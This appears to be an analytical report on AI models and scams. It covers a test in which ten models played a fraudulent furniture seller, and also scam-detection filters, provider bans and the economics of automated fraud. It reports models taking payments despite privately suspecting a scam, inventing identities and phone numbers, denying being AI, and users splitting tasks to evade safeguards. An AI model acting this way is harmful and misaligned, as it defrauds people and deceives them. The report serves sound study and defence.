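- The progressive buyer also wanted delivery within a day or two, on terms that didn't keep changing.
- The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept a firm delivery time, a split payment or a phone number as reassurance.
- The guarded buyer would not pay a stranger without some sign of a findable person, such as a full name or a phone number.

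Each model had 30 conversations with each buyer, 1,200 in all. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%), typically by the third turn. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

| Model | Weights | Refused | Warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or nothing settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 0 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
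| GLM 5.3 | Open | 0 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 9 | 4 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open | 0 | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 0 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | Open | 0 | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 3 | 4 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

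Grok refused to run the scam in all 120 conversations. At the other extreme, Kimi refused or warned the buyer in 13 of 120, and the buyer paid in 93% of the other 107.

The first three buyers paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller complied, and the guarded buyer paid in 21%. These rates are weak evidence about persuasion, because Squire's instructions largely determined what would work. For example, the cautious buyer would accept a split payment, and the seller was already instructed to offer one.

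The guarded buyer is more informative, since the seller's instructions contained no full name or phone number. Sonnet, GPT and Opus agreed to payment on delivery in 85 of their 90 conversations with this buyer. Nemotron mostly kept to its terms until the buyer left. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented an identity, and the buyer paid them in 46 of their 90 conversations. Kimi made up a phone number 16 times, and the buyer paid every time. All 33 invented numbers used the 555 prefix, which American films use for fictional numbers, so a person might have called before paying and found that the number didn't work.

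### Did the models know it was a scam?

The instructions don't mention that the furniture doesn't exist, and they even include how far the seller is willing to drive. An honest seller who wanted the delivery fee up front could have written similar instructions, so a model that complied had not necessarily agreed to defraud anyone.

This makes no difference to a victim, because a real scammer can write the same instructions. But it does affect how to interpret the 61%. The result may show how easily a scammer can hide the purpose of the work, whereas Squire concludes that willingness, not capability, now limits what models will do for scammers.

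Squire searched the models' messages and private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it replies, to find out what they had noticed. In 472 conversations, the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam. It refused or warned the buyer in 194, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and took the money anyway in 133. Among conversations in which the seller played its role, the buyer paid in 48% of those where the seller had recognised a possible scam and 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no sign of this. Recognising a possible scam therefore seems to have helped protect buyers, though not reliably.

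Sonnet accounts for 65 of the 133 cases, Kimi for 29 and Opus for 25. The seller's messages mentioned its suspicion in only three of the 133. The true total could be higher, because OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning and nobody could check the reasoning behind GPT's 90 payments.

Squire writes that in these cases the seller "knew it was scamming". That overstates some cases, because the count includes any model that merely asked itself whether this was a scam. In one conversation, Sonnet considered the question, decided that the sale looked legitimate and added, "I do intend to deliver". Sonnet could not deliver any furniture, but the statement fits its assigned role.

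Other cases are harder to excuse. DeepSeek wondered whether it was taking part in a scam but went ahead because it considered the exchange only role-play. Opus reasoned that splitting the payment protected the buyer, who would risk $35 instead of $70. This helps explain why, oddly, cautious buyers paid Opus in 14 of 30 conversations and credulous buyers in only five.

Squire recommends that models consider what the other person stands to lose as well as their own honesty. That test suits this scam because a model can't check whether its operator owns any patio furniture, but it can see that a buyer is about to pay a stranger for something unseen. Asking for payment on delivery would barely inconvenience an honest seller and would make the scam fail.

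### Refusals, warnings and concessions

Squire sorts the models' behaviour into five kinds, although the last of them is the absence of any protection:

- Grok stopped at once, usually in its first message, and told whoever had set the task that it was a scam.
- Muse often dropped the role and gave the buyer safety advice. In four conversations it then went back to selling, and three of those buyers paid.
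- Opus usually abandoned the scam but kept the conversation going as an honest sale. In 44 conversations it openly said that it was doing so.
- Sonnet and GPT took money from most of the easier buyers and gave way when the guarded buyer held out, without any hint that something was wrong.
- Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi generally played the scam as written.

Kimi refused more often than Opus (nine times to three), but buyers also paid it more often (99 times to 25). A test that only counted refusals would rank Kimi as the safer model, so Squire argues that tests should score what happens to the other person's money.

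By that measure, Sonnet and GPT look better than they do by refusal rate, but GPT's concessions may have been ordinary bargaining. It took money from all 90 of the easier buyers, and from all 30 in a smaller test that gave it more time to reason. If a model gives way only to buyers who insist on paying later, it protects the people who least need protection. Opus, by contrast, offered payment on delivery to 23 of the 30 credulous buyers.

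Refusals and warnings would also protect fewer people outside the laboratory. Squire's test software scanned each message for a refusal and ended the conversation when it found one. A scammer could use similar software to block the message and switch to a different model. An offer of payment on delivery is harder to catch automatically because it looks like part of a normal sale, but a scammer would soon notice that no money was arriving.

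### How far simulated buyers can be trusted

In Squire's experiment, each model played both seller and buyer, with no human participants, so a high payment rate could come from a willing seller, a gullible buyer or both. The buyers' instructions also mentioned a simulation, which may have made the buyers more cooperative.

In 35 conversations, Muse's buyers treated the seller's safety warning as a possible prompt injection, which people probably wouldn't do. A prompt injection is text planted to hijack a model's behaviour. Developers train models to ignore such text, and in at least one case that training led the buyer to ignore good advice and pay.

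Suspicion of a test appeared in the seller's reasoning in 90 of the 934 conversations where that reasoning was readable, mostly with Opus and Kimi. This may have made some sellers behave better than they would for a real scammer. One clue was a payment address ending in example.com, a domain reserved for illustrations. The experiment also covered only the conversation stage of one scam, in one language. A working scam would also need a marketplace account that survives moderation, a listing and a way to move the money.

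OpenAI's MakeMePay test, which the company has used in its safety reports on new models, also uses a conversation between two models. As Squire describes it, one plays a con artist, and the other has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much. Because the instructions openly assign the con artist role, the test measures how well the first model can manipulate the second once the first has agreed to try.

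A much larger simulation produced far fewer successful scams. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, covering ten types of fraud. They paired each of eight models with every other model and with itself, so their results depend less on how easily any one model is fooled. The scammer reached its goal in 4.1–5.4% of conversations, depending on the language. The victim identified the scam in about a third, and many others reached the ten-turn limit without a clear outcome. More than a fifth broke down, mainly because of a model's safety training.

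The victims' instructions probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 61%. Yuan and colleagues told their victims to act as ordinary people in a possibly suspicious situation, while Squire's buyers badly wanted the furniture and had a list of things that would persuade them to pay. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people would fall for a scam, and Yuan and colleagues warn against reading theirs as one.

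The researchers also had to leave out OpenAI's models, which refused every version of the request in the first turn. In Squire's test, a newer OpenAI model played the seller all 120 times. The two tests used different models, but their prompts also differed. The researchers' prompts laid out a fraud scenario, while Squire's described a furniture sale.

Splitting up a task can hide its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user building spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over several sessions.

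### Why filters miss romance-baiting

Companies also offer separate filters that scan messages for harmful content, whichever model wrote them. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on romance-baiting scams. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations, each covering a week of first contact and trust-building. Experts in these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if any message set off the filter.

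| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All three tools had a correct detection rate of 0.0% on the romance-baiting conversations, because every flag they raised was a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

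OpenAI's and Google's filters look for abusive language, not fraud, so they missed both the romance-baiting and the tax scams. Llama Guard's failure on romance-baiting is more informative, because it caught nearly all of the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. Romance-baiting uses neither in its first weeks. A scammer can ask how someone's dentist's appointment went in exactly the same words a friend would use.

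The test conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. A filter might catch that request, but in the scam compounds a senior worker takes over at that point, so the model's provider may never see the request.

The researchers also checked whether models would admit to being AI. They gave their romance agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times in total. None ever admitted it. All three models are now old, but the test shows that a customer's instructions could override a developer's general policy of honesty about being an AI.

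Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for signs of a scam, such as quickly growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. Such software could raise many false alarms, because scams may be a tiny share of all friendly conversations. Suppose one in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 scams and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

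### Looking at the whole account

A provider can reduce false alarms by looking at all of an account's activity. One chat about love and cryptocurrency is weak evidence of a scam, but it would be hard to find an innocent explanation for fifty chats in which the same account plays a wealthy young investor to a different person each time.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes tools for this kind of search. Classifiers check individual requests and replies, while Clio and hierarchical summarisation condense many conversations so investigators can look for patterns across them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also acts on tips from partners and public sources. After investigating, it bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shares findings with governments and other companies when relevant.

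Scammers' office work can expose them more clearly than their messages to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer with automated access, who together ran a partly automated romance scam. The workers asked ChatGPT for daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay, and one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. More careful criminals would keep such work off the account they use to message victims.

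OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another investigation, into a Cambodian network that the company found through a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed on identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. Such cooperation matters because WhatsApp can see which accounts contact large numbers of strangers, while OpenAI can see what the scammers ask its models to write.

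These reports show that providers find and remove scammers, but not what share they catch, because the reports cover only detected operations.

Bans may also work only briefly. The clearest example in Anthropic's 2026 report involves virologists rather than scammers. In May 2026, the company banned a service that secretly gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks. The service also sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, and a scammer's software could do the same.

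Providers could make new accounts more expensive by requiring an identity document or company registration before allowing automated access. But scam compounds already buy identities for their fake social media profiles, which cost $70 to $100 to set up, according to Gressel and colleagues. A scammer could afford that for an account that ran thousands of conversations, but not for one that lasted only an afternoon, so identity checks would work best alongside fast detection.

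Some people get access to a model without going through the checks. Anthropic found that one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and that hackers had used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. In both cases, the name on the account revealed little about who was using the model. Some business customers also have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their conversations, which makes it harder to look for patterns later.

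### Models that anyone can download

Monitoring and bans work only if the scammer has to use a model through a provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't read the conversations or close an account. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing, and the developer can't recall copies they have already downloaded.

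Six of Squire's ten models have open weights. Buyers paid them in 544 of 720 conversations (76%), compared with 193 of 480 (40%) for the four closed models. Squire reached the open models through commercial hosting companies, which could monitor their customers, but a scammer could run an open model without one. The Qwen model in the test is small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, and buyers paid it in 89 of 120 conversations, almost as often as they paid GPT.

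Open weights therefore limit how much scamming the providers of closed models can prevent. Even if every closed model refused perfectly, a scammer could still use the best open model, so the closed models' safeguards would prevent only the scams that the open model wasn't good enough to run. Using an open model was no disadvantage in this marketplace test. It might be a disadvantage in a month-long romance scam or a live phone call, but none of these studies compared open and closed models at those tasks under the same conditions.

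A single refusal may achieve little, as one political case shows. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. According to OpenAI, status reports that the user later asked ChatGPT to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described wider operations that used AI models running on the group's own machines.

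Many scammers still use commercial models, perhaps because these models are convenient and write well in many languages. Bans therefore delay scammers, even if they later switch to other models.

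## What automation does to costs, profits and the choice of victims

If a language model can be made to write the scammer's messages, a conversation that used to take a person hours costs a few cents. This makes existing scams more profitable, and scammers can afford to pursue people they used to ignore.

### Deciding who is worth a conversation

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how wasted effort determines a scammer's choice of targets. Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence, and most people who reply never pay. Herley calls a person "viable" if the scammer can get money out of them. Everyone else is a false positive, including someone who believes the story but whose bank blocks the payment.

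Suppose a share d of the population is viable. The scammer gains G from each viable person he pursues and loses C on each false positive. If the evidence about someone gives them a probability P of being viable, pursuing them pays on average when

P × G > (1 − P) × C, or equivalently P/(1 − P) > C/G.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the person is viable. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds for a random member of the population, d/(1 − d), multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The strength is how many times more common the evidence is among viable people than among everyone else. The scammer should therefore pursue a person only if the strength of the evidence exceeds

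((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 is viable and yields $2,000. If a false positive costs $20 in labour, the threshold is about 100, so the scammer should pursue only people with some feature that is at least 100 times as common among viable people as among others. If software can hold the conversation for $0.10, the threshold falls to about 0.5. Someone the scammer knows nothing about scores 1, which is above that threshold, so even strangers are worth pursuing.

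Talking to 10,000 random people costs about $1,000 with software and about $200,000 with human labour. In both cases, one person pays, which brings in $2,000.

A scammer with good information would still skip the worst prospects. Herley considers one who can rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. At a threshold of 100, this scammer pursues only about 5% of the viable people, because finding the rest would waste too much effort on non-viable ones. By the same formula, he would pursue about 90% of the viable people at a threshold of 0.5, along with 30% of everyone else.

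### Why crude opening lines lose their purpose

Herley used this reasoning to explain why so many scam emails mentioned Nigeria, although many people already associated the country with scams. On a website that collects such emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. A less suspicious story would have attracted more replies.

Herley answers that the extra replies would mostly have come from people who would never pay. An absurd story in the opening email drives these people away before the scammer spends any time or money on them, and those who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

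Another invented example shows how cheap conversations affect this filter. A scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 are viable and would pay $2,000 each. He can send a polished email or a crude one.

| | Polished email | Crude email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from viable people | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from everyone else | 9,920 | 450 |
| Result if each false positive costs $20 | $38,400 loss | $91,000 profit |
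| Result if each false positive costs $0.10 | $159,008 profit | $99,955 profit |

When each conversation costs $20, the scam is profitable only with the crude email. At $0.10, the crude email saves less than $1,000 in wasted conversations but loses 30 victims worth $60,000 in total. A scammer with software should therefore write the most believable message he can and use the software to find out who will pay.

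Herley inferred this explanation from the model and did not compare the profits of real scammers who used different emails. Some scammers may have copied a template that seemed to work. But the argument about costs doesn't depend on what they were thinking.

### Whom the cost of labour protected

The expense of conversations protected people with little money the most. Suppose a scammer thinks Joan and her neighbour are each as likely to be viable as anybody else, and knows that Joan has $140,000 and the neighbour has $2,000. If each false positive costs him $20, he needs evidence with a strength of 1.4 to pursue Joan, but 100 to pursue the neighbour. If each costs $0.10, the neighbour's threshold falls to 0.5, and both are worth a call.

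Very small scams also become possible. Squire notes that a scam that brings in a few dollars at a time is worth running only at a large scale, which used to mean paying many people to talk to victims. The 1,200 conversations in the free-furniture experiment cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, a $70 delivery fee would cover the cost of the language model if about one buyer in 4,600 paid it. If a worker earning $2.25 an hour spent ten minutes on each conversation, about one buyer in 190 would have to pay the fee to cover the worker's wages.

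People were also safer because they were vulnerable to different stories. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer pursues 34% of viable victims when the same scam works on all of them. If 20 different scams each work on only a twentieth of those people, he pursues 2%, because each group is so rare that looking for its members wastes too much effort. If the cost of a false positive fell 200-fold, as in the $20 and $0.10 example, the share would rise from 2% to about 80%, and a scam that works only on a small group, such as beekeepers, could become profitable.

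Labour costs also kept out some scammers. Herley describes a scammer who spends $20 on each attempt and can expect one victim in every 1,000 attempts. Even if each victim is worth far more than the $20,000 it costs on average to find one, a beginner with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding the first. At $0.10 an attempt, the same budget would pay for 100,000 attempts, enough to find about 100 victims.

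Beginners also have to learn how to predict who will pay. This requires examples of people who did, and Herley suggests that a very accurate prediction might take hundreds. When one person in 10,000 is viable, finding 200 of them at random takes two million conversations. Those would cost about $40 million at $20 each but $200,000 at $0.10. The 200 victims would pay $400,000, so at the lower price the scammer would make a profit while learning whom to target.

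In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) used the cost of labour to decide which attacks people could worry less about. He called an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with bulk phishing. Spear phishing and the correspondence that follows a Nigerian scam email were non-scalable, because each target needed separate work. Herley argued that everyone must defend against scalable attacks, and that defenders should choose which attacks to neglect from among the non-scalable ones.

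Conversations run by software are still non-scalable in the strict sense, since twice as many need twice as much computing, but that matters little when each one costs a few cents. Cost alone is therefore no longer a good reason to neglect spear phishing and long conversations.

### A profit model for automated phishing

Heiding and colleagues estimated how automation would change a phisher's income. Their formula multiplies the average payoff from a successful attack by the click rate and the conversion rate, then subtracts the cost of the message and of the phisher's time. They took the average payoff, $136, from industry estimates. Each automated message costs five cents, four for the language models and one for the internet domain it comes from. They allowed one minute of human time per message and valued it at $2.25 an hour, their estimate of the average wage worldwide.

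The middle case uses the 53.8% click rate from their trial and a conversion rate of 2.35%. Each message then earns

$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 − $0.05 = about $1.67.

Sixty messages an hour bring in about $100, and subtracting the wage leaves $98.

Heiding and colleagues also included the cost of building the software, which they estimated at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. The break-even size is the number of people the phisher must target to recover that cost. The last two columns below repeat their calculation with the 10% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found among university staff.

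| Conversion rate | Human expert, profit per hour | Automated, profit per hour | Break-even size | Automated at 10% clicks, profit per hour | Break-even size at 10% clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | 45,860 | −$0.35 | Never |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | 9,878 | $13.90 | About 69,500 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | 2,832 | $59.20 | About 16,300 |

The lower click rate reduces the middle estimate from $98 an hour to about $14. That is still well above the $2.25 wage, but the phisher has to target about seven times as many people to recover the cost of the software. At the lowest conversion rate, he roughly breaks even on each message and never recovers that cost.

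The comparison with human experts is less reliable than the table suggests. Heiding and colleagues counted 30 minutes of an expert's time for every recipient, but in their trial the experts wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. If those 30 minutes were counted once for all 24 recipients, the experts would have earned about $80 an hour in the middle case instead of $1.20. The $80 figure applies when a group of similar people will respond to the same message, and the $1.20 figure applies when each person needs a separate one.

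The paper also states that automation becomes more profitable than expert spear phishing for groups of around 5,000, whatever the conversion rate, but the figures in its table suggest a larger number. At the $2.25 wage, replacing the expert saves about $1.05 a message, so the software pays for itself after roughly 15,500 messages. At the average US wage of $34.55, it would do so after fewer than 1,000.

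### Why profit per hour stops being useful

The minute of human time in the automated case is an assumption, since Heiding and colleagues also write that full automation removes all manual work. The calculated hourly profit depends almost entirely on that minute. If the phisher spent one second on each message, the same formula would give a profit of about $6,000 an hour, and with no human time it would require dividing by zero.

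In these cases the phisher earns more only if he sends more messages, because he still makes about $1.67 from each one. Profit per hour is a good measure when working hours limit how much a person can do, but software removes that limit. The relevant measure is then the profit on each message multiplied by the number he can send before he reaches some other limit.

For the same reason, the paper's claim that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable is a poor guide to the harm to victims. The ratio depends heavily on how close the human expert's profit is to zero. In the table's middle row, automation is about 80 times as profitable per hour as the expert, and in the bottom row about 36 times. In the top row, the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless.

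### What happens after the click

The conversion rates, taken from ordinary marketing, are the weakest numbers in the calculation. They range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. People who visit a food shop's website often intend to buy food, but people who click a phishing link don't intend to give away a password. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate could be higher or lower, and there is no particular reason to expect it to fall within their range.

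The formula also uses the same conversion rate for every kind of message. If a personalised email attracts many extra clicks from curious people who then refuse to pay, its conversion rate should be lower than a plain email's.

The calculation leaves out any work after the click, which Heiding and colleagues say probably makes their profit estimates too high. In the middle case, about 43 people click for every one who pays. The profit would drop from $98 an hour to about $13 if a worker spent ten minutes with each person who clicked, but only to about $95 if software held those conversations for $0.10 each.

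Automating the conversation may matter more than automating the first email. If a phisher automates the email but still has to handle the replies by hand, the automation mostly moves the labour to a later stage.

### Accounts, phone numbers and domains

When labour no longer limits the number of conversations, the supply of other things may. Domains, for example, are scarce but cheap. According to Heiding and colleagues, spam filters typically flag a domain after it has sent about 100 emails, and a new one costs about $1. A million emails would therefore need 10,000 domains costing $10,000, or one cent per email, which matters only if each email earns very little.

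Social media accounts cost more. Gressel and colleagues found that the fake profiles scam compounds use cost $70 to $100. A $100 profile adds $0.10 per person if it can contact 1,000 people before the platform closes it, but $20 per person if it can contact only five. At $20, the threshold in the earlier example would be back at about 100, even if the conversation itself were free.

The same calculation applies to phone numbers, which lose their value once a phone company blocks them. The amount a scammer spends on a false positive therefore depends on how quickly companies find and close his accounts, as well as on the price of a language model. If every conversation risks a report that closes an expensive account, the scammer again has a reason to avoid people who are unlikely to pay, and crude opening lines could help him do that.

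### Why money mules may become the bottleneck

A scammer also needs somewhere to receive the money. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) argued that the supply of money mules, not of stolen passwords, limited how much criminals could steal from US bank accounts.

US rules largely protect customers whose passwords are stolen. If they report the theft promptly, they lose at most $50 and the bank has to refund the rest. The bank also tries to reverse the transfer, so a thief needs a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. Suppose the thief sends $9,000 from the stolen account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has in effect lost $8,100 to the thief.

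Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, give several signs that mules were scarce:

- Sellers offered stolen bank passwords for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that getting the money out was the hard part.
- Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every one that mules had the capacity to use.
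- The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the criminals.
- One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At that rate it would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all.

The prices are weak evidence because they are only asking prices. Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had documented an actual sale and many of the offers may themselves have been fraudulent. But the other signs support the same conclusion as the prices.

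If the number of money mules limits how much a group can collect, better persuasion adds little to its profits. Suppose a group can recruit ten mules a week, and each handles one payment of $10,000 and keeps a tenth. The group can take home at most $90,000 a week. It needs only ten victims a week to reach that limit, so an agent that persuaded 1,000 would earn it nothing more.

A shortage of mules also changes whom the group should target. When conversations cost little, people with little money become worth pursuing, but collecting a $70 delivery fee would waste a mule who can be used only once. Florêncio and Herley expected that thieves with more passwords than they could use would empty only the most promising accounts. A group with more persuaded victims than it could collect from would likewise choose those who could send the most. People with small savings would then be safer again,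 unless the group could take their money without a mule or pass many small payments through one account.

Mules are probably less of a bottleneck for today's scammers than they were for password thieves. When Joan makes the payment herself, the bank may refuse to refund her, so the scammer has less need of a mule to make the money unrecoverable. A mule still hides who receives the money and provides an account that looks ordinary, but a scammer can receive cryptocurrency without one.

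Agents might also make mules easier to recruit, since that takes the same kind of writing and conversation as the rest of the scam. Florêncio and Herley thought that criminals could steal passwords on an industrial scale but couldn't recruit mules on the same scale. Software that can interview thousands of applicants at once weakens that argument. But it can't create more people with bank accounts or stop a bank from closing an account after the first complaint.

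An agent could also take over some of the work of managing money mules. A mule who receives too much at once may keep it, while one who forwards large sums too quickly attracts the bank's attention. Florêncio and Herley thought balancing these risks might be harder than stealing passwords.

More recently, Satyam and colleagues modeled mule accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and communication channels as limited supplies that scammers must pay to replace once reported. They assumed this scarcity and did not measure it. There is therefore good reason to think that the need to move money still limits scammers, but there is no current estimate comparable to Cisco's.

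A scammer can persuade a victim, get the payment to a mule, and still end up with very little. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations that Krebs reported between 2010 and 2011. The thieves transferred about $5 million in total, and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. Five reported cases can't establish the usual recovery rate, and payments that victims authorise may be harder to reverse.

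### More scammers and fewer replies

The supply of victims is also limited. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to a common pasture where anyone may graze animals. Each phisher ignores how much he reduces the others' returns, so together they take less money than the pool of victims could have provided. New phishers keep arriving until the average one earns no more than he would in another job.

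A pool of victims can shrink as people lose their money or learn to recognise the scam, and as banks and email providers respond to common attacks. Herley's *Small World* (2013) shows that several attackers who pursue the same population always extract less in total than one attacker would alone. The loss is greater when viable victims are rare, because the attackers are all looking for the same few people.

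Automation should make this competition worse. The logic has not changed since 2009, when Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quoted Herley as saying, "The more automated, the lower the barrier to entry", and adding that returns fall as well. A scammer who rents a good agent has no lasting advantage over the next person who rents it.

Lower returns won't necessarily reduce the number of attacks, because automated phishing can stay profitable when too few people reply to make it worthwhile for human scammers. In the middle case of Heiding and colleagues' calculation, an automated message brings in about $1.72 before costs and costs five cents to send, ignoring the minute of human time. Its earnings could fall by 97% before it stopped being profitable. An individually written message from a human expert costs about $1.14, including labour, so it would stop being profitable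 after a fall of about a third.

These messages do some harm to everyone who receives them. If Joan gets 30 false bank alerts a week, she may become harder to fool, but she may also ignore a real one.

Saturation could eventually make scammers selective again. In the earlier example, suppose competition reduced the share of viable people from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Even at $0.10 per false positive, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 5, and a random stranger would no longer be worth a conversation. Scammers might then look for people who had already lost money to a scam. Herley suggests that victims of a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a false offer to recover their losses, so past victims could become more attractive targets as other people grew more careful.

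If persuasion becomes cheap and money mules remain scarce, most of the profit should go to whoever controls the mules. This may already have happened with stolen passwords. If a password sells for 5% of the account's balance, whoever manages to empty the account keeps up to 95%.

### When forced labour is still cheaper

Squire cites an estimate by UN investigators that scam compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to work. Cheap software doesn't necessarily make this labour unprofitable, because the compounds don't pay ordinary wages.

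In Heiding and colleagues' calculation, automation saves 29 minutes of work on each individually written message but adds four cents in computing costs. The human message is therefore cheaper if an extra hour of work costs less than about eight cents, even before counting the cost of building the software. No ordinary employer could pay so little, but a compound that holds its workers captive has already paid for the building, guards and food, so another hour of their work may cost it almost nothing.

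But a group that is starting or expanding would have to pay for more buildings, guards and workers, while software needs only more computing. Existing compounds may therefore keep using forced labour for some time after it stops being worthwhile for new groups.

A worker may also be worth paying more for if he gets more people to pay. Suppose a romance-baiting victim is worth $10,000, and a worker succeeds with 2% of targets while an agent succeeds with 1.5%. The worker brings in an average of $50 more per target. Ten hours of his time per target at $2.25 an hour would cost $22.50, so he would still be the better choice, as long as the group had enough mules to receive the extra payments. For a $70 delivery fee, the same difference in success would be worth only 35 cents per target, and the agent would clearly be the better choice.

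Forced labour will therefore probably last longest in scams with large payoffs and in work that software can't do, such as passing a bank's identity checks. Workers' faces and documents could eventually be more useful to a scam compound than their ability to chat.

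## How far criminals have automated, and what was forecast

Software could now do most of the work in a scam cheaply, but criminals don't adopt every profitable method. None of the operations that Gressel and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have described ran from first contact to cash-out without human help. One came close in April 2026 by selling fake companionship on dating apps for small sums instead of going after victims' savings.

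### Inside the compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The compounds assign staff to different stages of the scam. Hook workers open social media accounts with phone numbers and identities that the boss has bought, then message strangers. In the first few conversations, they must find out the target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. Herley's model predicts this kind of filtering when every conversation takes labour.

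Line workers then follow scripts for weeks or months. One survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, said workers "just had to copy and paste", although they also had long training in how to make a target feel valued.

Senior staff take over for the sinker stage. They move the victim to a fake investment platform, often allow a few small withdrawals to build confidence, and then press for larger sums. One worker had heard from a team leader that a copy of the platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

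The paper's best-known figure is that 87% of scam labour consists of scripted conversation. It comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers reconstructed from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. Roughly 260 people handled the scripted conversations in the hook and line stages, and the other 40 or so handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical systems. Other compounds may divide the work differently. A division that automated all 260 conversation jobs would still need about 40 people for the remaining work.

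### What the workers used AI for

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty of them reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers used AI to polish rough drafts, translate messages, and draft replies to victims' latest messages, but a person sent each message. They also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls meant to convince victims that a persona was real.

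Automation had only reached the pilot stage. At most 11 of the 34 people (fewer than 35%) described practices such as generating varied opening messages, sharing libraries of successful prompts, or having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues had reports of software running the hook, but not the whole line or a whole scam.

Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than automated access to a model. Some compounds also ransom workers at the end of their time there, and software can't replace that income. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the syndicates may not "yet feel forced to automate".

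The insiders gave different reasons for keeping senior staff on the sinker. The stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Whoever runs it must improvise, notice when the victim is wavering, and coordinate the fake platform with the laundering. Gressel and colleagues write that all 145 accounts placed this stage with senior specialists, although their appendix counts systematic hand-offs in 127 (88%).

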